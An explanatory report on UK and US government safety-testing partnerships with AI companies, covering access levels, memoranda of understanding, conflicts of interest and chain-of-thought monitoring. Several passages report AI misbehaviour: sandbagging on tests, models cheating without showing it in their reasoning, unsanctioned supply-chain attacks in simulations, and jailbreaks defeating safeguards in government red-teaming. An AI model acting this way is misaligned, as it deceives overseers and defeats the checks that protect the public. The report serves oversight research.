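# Research partnerships between governments and AI companies on safety: what shared model access and joint publication can and cannot accomplish

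## What the partnerships are and what they exchange

In a research partnership on AI safety, an AI company lets a government body examine its models, often before their public release, and the two sometimes publish their findings together. These partnerships began in 2023. The companies are the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, chiefly OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). The two government bodies that do most of the work are the UK AI Security Institute (the UK institute) and a smaller testing body (the US center) inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement agency.

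Most of this work is testing. Government scientists try to find out whether a model could help someone develop a weapon or attack a computer network. They also try to bypass the safeguards meant to stop the model from giving such help, and they look for behavior that nobody asked for, such as deceiving its operators. Testing done before the company releases the model is called pre-deployment testing. Companies in both countries take part voluntarily.

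### The two government bodies

The British government founded the UK institute in November 2023, the same month as the first international AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park. Its founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute was to evaluate advanced systems, do basic safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and the public. According to the same paper, it is not a regulator, does not declare any system safe, and takes no responsibility for a company's decision to release one.

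The AI Security Institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, renamed it. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) explained that the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would leave bias and freedom of speech to others. Its founding paper had listed bias and discrimination among the things to test. The remaining risks were mostly ones about which a government knows things that a company does not.

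The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year in funding, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. A Budget package in late 2026 included £120 million for the institute, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

The US center has had three names in a shorter life. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute, as FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* recounts. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a change that ARI's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported at the time. The page that now describes it, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, bears the name it took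 in autumn 2026, "super intelligence" being President Trump's preferred term for AI. The center serves as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It works with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*

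The US center's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The article also reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, therefore spends far less on AI safety testing than Britain, which is home to none of them.

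Neither body can demand a model or block a release. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) rate the UK institute's work highly but point out that it depends on the companies' goodwill. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of MPs, says that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or hear of incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about a risk. The testing framework that the White House finalized in August 2026 is also voluntary (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

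British governments have talked about changing this for some time. Before the institute was renamed, ministers promised to put it on a statutory footing, though they aimed to strengthen its voluntary role, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. In October 2026 the government tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. Smith (2026), who criticized the measure in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read it as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and to require tests of their models. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described a narrower purpose, to learn how AI-related security incidents occur and prevent repeats, and noted that secondary legislation would have to follow. A month later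 the MPs on the committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI.

### What each side gives and gets

Matt Clifford, who represented the prime minister at the Bletchley summit, told MPs a week later about an agreement between nine prominent developers and a group of governments to work together on testing the companies' next models before release (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). He said companies should not do this alone because they do not know enough about the most extreme cyber and biological threats to test for them, and because they face commercial pressure to release early. OpenAI finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 and then tested it for six months, but it had no serious rival at the time. Clifford expected the pressure to be very large the next time, because customers have to wait for the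 product while it is tested.

Only the first of these gives a company a reason to want a government tester. The public has reason to want one because of the second, but a voluntary arrangement does little to address it, since the company still sets the release date.

The UK institute can draw on people who study real weapons and attackers because it works with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, and with the National Cyber Security Centre. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute's pre-deployment tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. These tests give the company expert security work on its product before an attacker probes it.

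Companies also gain credibility. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that developers increasingly use the results of outside tests to show governments and others that a model is safe enough to release. The UK institute, however, refuses to declare anything safe, as techUK (2024), the British technology industry's trade body, has also stressed to its members. A company can truthfully write that a government institute tested its model, and a reader may well mistake that for approval.

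In return, the company provides access to the model, information about it, and staff time. It also takes on some risk. Charnock and colleagues describe how an evaluator could leak trade secrets or take what they have learned about one developer's methods to a competitor. A version of the model without safeguards would also be useful to a criminal who obtained it. They think these risks can be managed with tools that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, audit trails and non-disclosure agreements. Testing can also go wrong without any ill will. The AI Security Institute has published an incident report on unsanctioned behavior by an AI agent during a routine cyber evaluation, and in October 2026 it published an update on the security changes it had made since.

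The government gets early knowledge of what models can do. When the UK institute began, most evaluations of advanced models took place inside the companies, and no outsider could verify the results. The institute now has early access to models and what it calls privileged access to the companies' development methods. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* quotes the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, who described the benefit as scientific capability inside government to understand these systems as they evolve, "not after the fact". Officials who learn a few months early what a model will be able to do can warn hospitals or power companies, or at least avoid being surprised.

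Governments also have secrets to protect, such as test questions about biological weapons, which show what the state worries about and what it knows. Clifford told the MPs that the early British agreements provided for "logging-free access", under which the company would not use the testers' inputs in any future version of the model.

A government has more to lose than a company if a partnership ends. The company loses some useful advice and some credibility, while the government can no longer examine unreleased models, and Britain has no leading developer of its own to turn to. Narayan acknowledged this dependence in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, saying that anyone "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be clear-eyed about how permanent any outcome is.

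### Levels of access

"Access to a model" can range from typing questions into the product that everyone else uses to holding the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that make up the model itself. Clifford's rule of thumb was that governments should at least be able to test a model in the form the public will get. That means a chat window for a chatbot, or the full model if the company plans to publish the weights.

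Several kinds of access fall between these ends. A company can supply a reduced-safeguard model, from which it has removed some or all of the training that makes the model refuse requests. It can let testers switch off the classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones, or it can show testers the scores those classifiers assign. It can show them the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. It can also allow fine-tuning, which is further training on material the tester selects.

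Charnock and colleagues sort these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level combines a depth of access to the model, an amount of information from the company, and a length of time.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers; snapshots from different points in training; reduced-safeguard version; chain of thought; classifiers on or off | Standing instructions given to the model; topics left out of training; safeguards and their measured performance; brief statements about the company's own tests | At least 20 business days |
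| AL2 | All of AL1, plus fine-tuning on the tester's data, log-probabilities and classifier responses | All of AL1, plus tool settings and a detailed account of how the company ran its own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | All of AL2, plus the model's internal activity, deeper forms of fine-tuning and full access to the classifiers | All of AL2, plus a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and the thresholds at which filters act | More than 20 business days |

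To see what difference the levels make, suppose a tester wants to know whether a model could guide an untrained person through a difficult step in growing a dangerous virus. The tester asks the model for this guidance, and it refuses.

When a model refuses a request, someone who has access only to the public product can conclude little more than that this wording didn't produce help that day. They can't tell whether the model lacks the information or has it but refused to provide it, and the difference matters a great deal because users regularly find ways around refusals.

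At AL1, the tester asks the reduced-safeguard model the same question. If the model answers correctly, the dangerous ability exists and public safety depends on the safeguards. The tester can then switch the classifiers back on and see whether they catch the answer. A wrong answer is harder to interpret. The chain of thought may show whether the model was confused or quietly refusing, but a more skillful prompt might still have produced the right answer.

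AL2 reduces that doubt. The tester can fine-tune the model on laboratory protocols and ask again, and a model that still fails probably lacks the ability. Log-probabilities also help the tester measure rare successes. A model writes one fragment of text at a time and assigns a probability to each candidate for the next fragment. Log-probabilities are the logarithms of these probabilities. Suppose a model would give one particular correct instruction once in a thousand attempts. A tester who asks a hundred times has less than a one in ten chance of seeing it, but a determined user can keep asking. With log-probabilities, the tester can calculate the one in a thousand chance directly by multiplying the probabilities of the instruction's successive fragments, though only for a wording chosen in advance.

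The model may also be able to do the task but underperform because it has recognized a test, which researchers call sandbagging. At AL3, the tester can examine the model's internal activity for signs of this. Charnock and colleagues report that such methods have worked best at exposing hidden behavior in models with public weights. But as of January 2026, they had found no case in which outside evaluators had tried these methods on a closed model, one whose weights the company keeps private. Testers of the leading closed models therefore had the weakest tools for establishing what a government would most like to conclude, that a model cannot do something and is not hiding the ability.

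The three levels are a proposal based on what companies have disclosed, and actual tests do not fit them neatly, most clearly in how long they last. The 20 business days come from a European Union code of practice for general-purpose AI, which treats that period as appropriate for most evaluations. The UK institute, one of the best-equipped evaluators in the world, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, so its test was too short for even the lowest level. Depth cannot fully make up for the lack of time, because a tester with a few days cannot design a new experiment or repeat a failed one, and can make little use of extensive company documents.

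### From agreement to public report

A typical test begins with agreements at several levels. In a political commitment such as the one at Bletchley, companies agree to cooperate with governments in general. A memorandum of understanding (MoU) between one company and one government body sets out what the two intend to do together, usually without legally binding either; the UK institute has a research MoU with Google DeepMind. Contracts, non-disclosure agreements and rules of engagement then govern the practical details. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) finds that companies usually grant access to non-public information through contracts written for each case, whose terms the public rarely sees. Several of these researchers work for organizations that evaluate AI companies and would benefit from stronger auditing, but readers can easily check that few such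 contracts are public.

Next the company supplies a snapshot, a saved version of the model from one point in its training. An early snapshot leaves more time for testing, but the company may keep changing the model, so the version tested may differ from the one released. A late snapshot is closer to the released model but leaves only days for testing. Either way, the testers largely have to rely on the company's account of how the two versions differ. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor must take on trust. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest of their four grades, and they consider the top two not yet feasible.

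The testers then test the model during the time window and report privately to the company. The company may fix a weakness, dispute the finding, or release the model anyway. The UK institute sensibly keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can prepare a model for the test, but this makes the results harder for other scientists to check.

The first public mention of a government test is often in the system card, a report that a company publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. The company writes the card and decides how much of the government's work to include. The card can still be informative. Charnock and colleagues, for example, took the figure of less than a week from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

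Sometimes the government body also publishes its own report. In September 2026, the UK institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a Commons committee that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. On September 28, the institute published its finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Such attacks tamper with software that other programs rely on.

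Before a report appears, the company may have a right to review it. The mildest form of review lets the company read the draft and point out errors. Stronger forms let it require deletions or a delay. Some of this is justified, because a test report may contain a working method for defeating a safeguard or details about a pathogen, and testers do make mistakes. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct facts without undue influence on the conclusions. But an outsider who sees only the finished report cannot tell whether a deleted paragraph would have helped an attacker or embarrassed the company. Unless the terms of the review are public, readers have to guess how much to infer from what a report leaves out.

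### Four questions to ask of a partnership

Two partnerships can look alike in a press release and differ in almost everything that matters. Four questions bring out the differences, and they apply just as well to governments and researchers who have worked with companies in other industries:

- What could the outsiders see?
- Who chose the questions?
- Who controlled publication?
- What could the government do with the result?

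The outsiders can draw conclusions only from what they could see, as the virus example shows. That depends on their access to the company's documents and the length of the test, as well as their access to the model.

The choice of questions matters because a rigorous test can still address the wrong one. A company that invites a government to attack its biological safeguards may get an excellent study of those safeguards, while nobody examines how the model behaves inside the company before release. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should define their own criteria, not merely confirm the approach the company has chosen.

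Control of publication determines whether anyone else can use the findings. It includes formal rights of review and less visible influence, since testers who hope to receive the next model have a reason to be tactful about the current one.

A testing body can use its results to advise the company and brief ministers. If it finds a serious danger and the company disagrees, the UK institute can take no further action itself. The MPs who examined this in 2026 recommended giving a separate regulator, not the institute, the power to delay or prohibit a release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. They wanted the institute to supply technical evidence to ministers. A government may also have other powers, such as export controls, but these belong to other departments and were not designed for acting on test results.

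## The research agreement between Google DeepMind and the UK institute, December 2025

On December 11, 2025, Google DeepMind and the British government announced two agreements. A government-wide MoU covers public services, science and AI security, and a second, between the company and the UK institute, covers research. The institute had tested the company's models since its founding, and they now planned to study more basic questions together.

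### What the two agreements contain

The wider agreement, the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), is public in full. Science secretary Liz Kendall and Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis signed it. It is voluntary and not legally binding, and runs for 36 months, until about the end of 2028. The company agrees to give the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models", meaning its most advanced ones. It also agrees to share information about what its models can do, including signs that AI progress is speeding up, and to work with the government on defending the country against cyberattacks.

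The MoU does not define "priority technical access". It does not require access before release, set a minimum number of days, or entitle testers to a model with reduced safeguards or to the chain of thought. The same MoU gives British scientists "priority access" to the company's research tools, which suggests that "priority" mostly means getting access ahead of most other users. Google DeepMind could comply by providing a finished model, with every safeguard on, a day before launch. It may provide much better access in practice, since the MoU leaves room for separate binding contracts. The MoU also has no rule on who may publish test results.

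The text of the research MoU does not appear to be public. Outsiders know about it only from two short announcements, one from each side. In Google DeepMind's announcement, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) wrote that the company would share access to its proprietary "models, data and ideas". They also listed joint publications, technical discussions and more research by mixed teams. The UK institute's announcement, *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, mentions joint publications and shared access to data and ideas, but not to models.

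The difference may mean little, because the government-wide MoU already covers models. But research can require more than testing a finished model. To learn how training changes a model's reasoning, for example, researchers have to train several versions in different ways and compare them. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether Google DeepMind agreed to that.

### The research areas

Isaac and Larter name three areas of joint research: monitoring chains of thought, "socioaffective misalignment", and the effects of AI on the economy. The institute names only the first and last and calls them "initial" areas. The difference probably does not reflect a disagreement, since Fortune (2025) attributed all three areas to the government and the company together.

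Socioaffective misalignment is when a model follows its instructions correctly but still behaves in ways that are bad for people. For example, a lonely man might ask a chatbot for company every evening, and it might provide this so well that he stops seeing his friends. A test for disobedience would find nothing wrong, because the chatbot did what he asked. Researchers would have to follow users over months to see the harm. A company with millions of users can do this much more easily than a government laboratory, so the agreement's usefulness for this research depends heavily on whether the "data" it covers includes records of how people use Gemini, which is unclear from both announcements.

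In their economic research, the partners want to help predict long-term effects on the labor market. They plan to simulate real work tasks, which experts will score and validate. The researchers will then sort the tasks by features such as complexity and how well they represent actual work. Such a study can show that a model does a bookkeeper's tasks well. The forecast will also need other evidence, because whether firms then employ fewer bookkeepers also depends on prices, the law and what customers will accept.

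Isaac and Larter present the first two areas as work that Google DeepMind had already begun. The institute had its own reasons to study monitoring, so it did not just adopt the company's agenda. Still, all three areas concern AI in general, and none commits the company to a public examination of a particular Gemini model.

### The paper on chain-of-thought monitoring

The first area builds on *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a July 2025 position paper that both parties cite as earlier joint work. In it, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue that developers can catch some misbehavior by reading what models write while they think, but that they could easily lose this ability.

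The argument starts from how companies train reasoning models, which produce a long chain of thought. Training mostly rewards the model for a correct final result and ignores the text that led to it. This puts little pressure on the model to make its chain of thought look good, so the text may include things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as a plan to cheat. A monitor, typically a second AI model, reads the chain of thought and flags suspicious passages. The company can then block the model's action, replace it with a safer one or examine it more closely.

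A model that intended harm might have to write its plan down. Nearly all of the most advanced models use a design called the Transformer, which passes information up through a fixed stack of layers each time the model writes a fragment of text. Information can get from the top back to the bottom only through the text, which the model rereads before it writes the next fragment. A model with 100 layers can take at most 100 steps in sequence before it has to write something. If it writes 1,000 fragments, each building on the last, it can take up to 100,000 steps. A plan that needs thousands of consecutive steps therefore has to pass through the written text at some point.

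Models also write out reasoning that they could have done silently. Researchers have found phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" in chains of thought. Korbak and colleagues trust this habit less than they trust models' need to write out some of their reasoning, because a model that knows someone is reading might drop the habit.

If a model needs to write out its reasoning to complete a task, some of that reasoning will appear in the text, but the incriminating part may not, and in principle a model could give ordinary words a private meaning. Korbak and colleagues think that today's models normally write in a way people can follow because they first learned from human language. They leave open whether the most serious harms require long reasoning.

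Much of the paper is about how developers could lose this access to the model's reasoning. If they greatly expand training that rewards only results, the chain of thought may drift away from readable English. If they train the chain of thought directly, for example to make it shorter or less offensive, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well but differs from the reasoning it uses. Training the final answers to look good can have a similar effect, because the same parts of the model produce both the answer and the chain of thought. New designs may let models reason at length in strings of numbers without writing any of it down.

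The paper therefore recommends that developers find ways to measure how well a monitor can read a model, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release the model. If the reasoning became less readable during training, for instance, a developer might go back to an earlier snapshot. But the paper accepts that a developer might give up a little readability for a large gain in safety. It takes no position on whether developers should show users the chain of thought, since doing so could push companies to train it to look respectable.

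The paper has 41 authors. Eleven worked at Google DeepMind, six at the UK institute, six at OpenAI and five at Anthropic. Most of the others came from non-profit research groups, universities and smaller AI companies. Tomek Korbak of the institute and Mikita Balesni of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, were joint first authors. The three senior authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

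Competitors rarely agree in public on something that could restrict how they build their products. The breadth of the list probably also helps explain why the requests are so mild. In the abstract, the authors ask developers only to "consider" how their decisions affect monitoring. Formally, the authors speak for themselves, not for their employers, but the institute lists *Chain of thought monitorability* among its own research, and Isaac and Larter describe it as a collaboration between the teams.

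The paper reports no new experiment and needed no access to an unreleased model. It was valuable because it got people from rival companies and a government to name the same danger, and this had some effect. Six months later, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) cited it and made much the same recommendations, including using monitorability as a key measure in decisions about development and release. The forum is an industry body that Google DeepMind helped to found, and its members are free to ignore the brief's recommendations.

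The institute's later research supports the worry. For *Loss of Oversight* (2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from companies, governments, non-profit groups and universities. They concluded that the chain of thought is currently the most informative signal for monitoring, but that it is under significant pressure and no replacement is mature enough. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it, often without any reasoning about it in the chain of thought. That fits the 2025 argument, since a simple cheat may take too few steps for the model to need to write anything down. It also means that on easy tasks, a chain of thought that shows no cheating is weak evidence of good behavior.

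### Results by late 2026

Little is public about what the research agreement has produced. The institute's index of its posts, *Updates on AISI's work*, runs to October 26, 2026, and no title or summary after the announcement names Google DeepMind. Ten months is a short time for this kind of research, and the company's scientists may have contributed to work whose summary does not name them. In July 2026, for example, the institute described attacking several AI companies' internal monitors to find weak points, without identifying the companies in the summary.

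The institute has published work in both areas on its own list without any visible involvement from Google DeepMind. *Loss of Oversight* has five authors, all of whom wrote it for the institute. In February 2026 the institute published a pilot study of how much AI raises workers' productivity on common tasks, which it carried out with the government's new Future of Work Unit.

The same index includes evaluations of named models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and of Chinese models such as Kimi K3. No title or summary mentions Gemini. The institute tests Google DeepMind's models, as the company and Fortune have reported, but its posts contain far less information about them than about those of the company's two main competitors.

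### The terms other companies agreed to

The UK government had already signed two similar agreements in 2025, the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* in February and the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* in July. In May 2026 the institute added a partnership with Microsoft. Its terms are known only from a short notice by the institute, *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, and from Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, which also covers a separate agreement with the US center.

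| | Google DeepMind (government-wide MoU) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Announcements only |
| Access to models | "Priority technical access" | No mention | No mention | Joint testing of Microsoft's models |
| Work with the institute | Information exchange and joint research | Continued research on capabilities and security risks | "May include" information sharing and safety research | Methods for testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards; chatbots in sensitive situations |
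| Other subjects | Public services, schools, science, cyber defense | Public services, science, supply chains, startups | Public services, data centers, justice, defense, education | None announced |
| Duration | 36 months | None stated | None stated | None announced |
| Purchasing by government | No advantage or disadvantage in competitions; no intended conflict of interest | Future decisions left open | Future decisions left open | None announced |

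Google DeepMind's memorandum of understanding has the firmest terms of the three published. It is the only one that includes a commitment to provide access to models, and the only one with an end date. OpenAI's lists what the two sides may do. The one distinctive offer in Anthropic's is data from its Economic Index, which tracks how people use its models at work and could help the government see how jobs are changing.

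Yet the institute has published far more about models from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose MoUs do not promise access. The wording of an MoU is evidently a poor guide to how much the public will learn, which must depend instead on unpublished contracts or working relationships.

### The government as tester and customer

The MoU that promises the institute access to models also covers products that Google would like the government to use. Google DeepMind and Google Cloud will explore "Gemini for Government", a version for departments. Computer Weekly's *Google DeepMind partners with UK government to deliver AI* describes it as a way to cut bureaucracy and automate routine work. The company will also try to develop a version of Gemini that is based on England's national curriculum and meets the government's expectations for safety in education.

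Officials were already using Gemini. They were trying out Extract, a tool that turns old planning documents into digital data in 40 seconds instead of two hours. In a Northern Ireland pilot, Gemini saved teachers an average of ten hours a week, according to the government. Google had also committed to invest £5 billion in British AI infrastructure and research, and agreed to help modernize the government's computer systems.

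In the MoU, Google DeepMind also agrees to support a technology deal between Britain and the United States. That deal, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* and the British government, covers the promotion of AI exports, including models, and cooperation between the UK institute and the US center.

An unfavorable test result could embarrass a department that has bought the company's product, or a minister who has praised its investment. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* raised a similar concern about the OpenAI agreement, that officials who depend on a company's tools may favor the company when they make policy. It also noted that the agreement leaves Britain free to buy from a competitor, and it gives no example of a decision that these incentives changed.

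A customer also has reason to want honest tests, because it will suffer if the product fails. This incentive is strongest before the purchase. Once a department has built a service around a model, a serious finding means delay, expense and public explanations, so officials may hope to hear that the problem is manageable.

The government does buy from several AI companies. It says that by mid-2025 it was using OpenAI's GPT-4o in Consult, a tool that sorts public responses to consultations. The science department later chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with advice for people looking for work. Having several suppliers makes it easier to drop one. It does less to reduce a bias in favor of AI as a whole, since a government that has promised better services through AI may not welcome bad news about any supplier.

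The main safeguard offered is the procurement clause in the Google DeepMind MoU. Under this clause, the science department intends to follow procurement law, and taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company or its affiliates in any competition for contracts. Neither side intends to do anything that could create an organizational conflict of interest in a future purchase. The Anthropic and OpenAI MoUs have only a sentence saying that they do not prejudice future procurement decisions.

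This clause addresses unfairness to Google's competitors. If Microsoft bids against Google to supply an assistant for civil servants, the MoU should not count for either of them. The clause does not address the risk that a purchase could influence the institute's evaluation. It does not require the department to keep officials who want to use Gemini away from the institute's findings, or to consult the institute before buying. Like the rest of the MoU, the clause is not binding, although procurement law applies regardless.

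It also says little about what happens before companies compete for a contract. Google DeepMind may offer departments help from its engineers, who would learn what those departments need. Such cooperation can lead to a product. Anthropic says the GOV.UK assistant builds on its MoU and is one of the first major outcomes of the work that followed, but it does not say whether other companies competed for the job. This is not evidence of improper treatment, but the partnership and the product were plainly connected even though procurement decisions had been left open.

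By June 2026 the institute was part of the Cabinet Office, the department at the center of the British government, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page. This partly separates the testers from the science department, which negotiated the MoUs and chose Anthropic for GOV.UK. Both still answer to the same prime minister, who welcomed the Google DeepMind partnership in person.

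### Company money and former company staff

The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Some of the companies the institute tests have contributed to it. The fund began in July 2025 with more than £15 million from backers that included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud computing business. In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft joined and the total reached £27 million, according to the UK institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

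The most important protection is that the money goes to outside researchers, such as economists at Yale and physicists at Stanford, and not to the people who test models. OpenAI's gift is also less than a tenth of the institute's own yearly funding.

In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI states that its grant does not influence how the institute selects projects and only increases the number of already approved proposals that receive money. The timing makes this believable, because applications to *The Alignment Project* closed in September 2025 and the published timetable scheduled the institute's decisions for that November, three months before OpenAI's contribution became public. The institute received more than 800 applications and shortlisted 101, and expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals.

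OpenAI's assurance covers the choice of projects in that round, but not the institute's interest in keeping its donors. An organization that hopes for another £5 million from a company has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if the money never reaches the testing team. Another donation may be unlikely for now. The institute had planned a second round for the summer of 2026, but by August *The Alignment Project* had closed to applications, and the institute said it was unlikely to run a similar program that year.

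Google DeepMind is not among the fund's backers. However, one of its research scientists, Sydney Levine, sits on the seven-member advisory board, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The UK institute says these advisers guide the project's direction and research focus. One seat in seven gives Google DeepMind little control, particularly since most other members work at universities.

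Staff link the institute to DeepMind more closely than money does. The institute advertises that its technical team includes senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and by February 2024, three months after its founding, it had recruited leaders from DeepMind. It could hardly do its work without people who have trained advanced models, because they know where the weaknesses tend to be and can tell when a company's explanation makes no sense. But they may also have friends at their old employer, own shares in it, or hope to return for a much higher salary. Less is public about how many of the institute's staff leave for the companies, a move that would give testers the strongest reason to be lenient.

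None of the three published MoUs sets a waiting period before a tester can join a company whose model they have examined, or bars a company's former employees from testing its models. Any protection against conflicts of interest has to come from the general rules for civil servants on outside interests and later jobs.

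## Government testing of safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI, 2024 to 2026

The UK institute's published work with Anthropic and OpenAI began in late 2024, when it and the US center were both still called the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI and US AISI). They jointly tested one new model from each company before its release and published long technical reports. In 2025 they attacked the companies' safeguards over several months while engineers fixed the weaknesses the testers found.

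### The joint tests of late 2024

The first joint test examined an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on October 22, 2024. The second examined o1, an early reasoning model that OpenAI released on December 5. Each government body ran its own tests, compared methods with the other, and shared initial findings with the company before release. They published the results after release, on November 19 for Claude and December 18 for o1.

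The tests of Claude and o1 both covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development. Only the Claude test covered safeguards. For o1, specialists from the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and two other parts of the US government helped the American team. The British team withheld its biological findings both times.

The public summaries describe the testers' access as lasting a "limited period" but don't give the number of days. In that time the staff tried each model on practice tasks, corrected faults in their own setup, and then ran the full set. The main scores below come from two US AISI and UK AISI reports, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Each model's score is shown next to that of the best older model in the same test.

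| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best older model | o1 | Best older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level hacking challenges (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model, where 100% is the best human result (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

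Some of these gaps are tiny, since a single challenge out of 40 accounts for 2.5 percentage points. The clearest change was that o1 solved three cryptography problems that no other model had solved. Its score on the apprentice-level challenges is uncertain because the governments published two figures, 36% in the summary and 46% in the technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). If the first is correct, o1 was well behind the best older model, and if the second is correct, it was level.

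In their technical report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers not to treat the test results as a sign that the model was safe or fit for release. They had spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so a user with more money and patience might get more out of the model. They also expected users to find better techniques after the release, including ways around the safeguards.

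The safeguards did badly. The British team tested the new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse, that it had developed against the previous version and did not adapt. The new model complied with 78% of requests from a public collection of harmful requests on the first attempt, and with 98% at least once in five attempts. The attack did not make the model noticeably less capable. Its score on difficult science questions went from 60.6% to 60.1%.

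The American team had another AI model grade the answers for helpfulness on a scale of 1 to 5. Without any attack, 98% of the answers to harmful requests scored 1. Under each of four attacks, most of which were already public, at least half scored 4 or 5. The British team concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person, and noted that earlier research had found the same of other companies' models.

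### What the testers received in 2025

On September 12, 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both published accounts of closer collaboration with the US and UK governments. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two projects. The US center looked for security flaws in ChatGPT agent, a product that operates a web browser and other software for its user. The UK institute attacked the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 to develop biological weapons.

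The UK institute began in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave it:

- unreleased prototypes of the safeguards
- reduced-safeguard models
- internal guidance on which biological requests to block
- the chains of thought of the AI models that monitor conversations for danger
- test configurations with some protections switched off, including the system that bans suspicious accounts

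The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI also built special configurations for the testers in response to what they had found.

Anthropic describes similar testing in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Both government bodies attacked its Constitutional Classifiers on models that included Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic says it gave the testers early versions of the classifiers, models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, design documents, a list of known weaknesses and the classifiers' scores. At critical times, the testers were in touch with Anthropic's engineers every day.

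The scores save testers a great deal of time because they show how close a request came to getting through, whereas an ordinary attacker learns only whether the system blocked it. Testers can also compare the unprotected model's answers with those they get from the protected one. If a jailbreak produces an answer that is much worse than the unprotected model's, the safeguards have still done some good.

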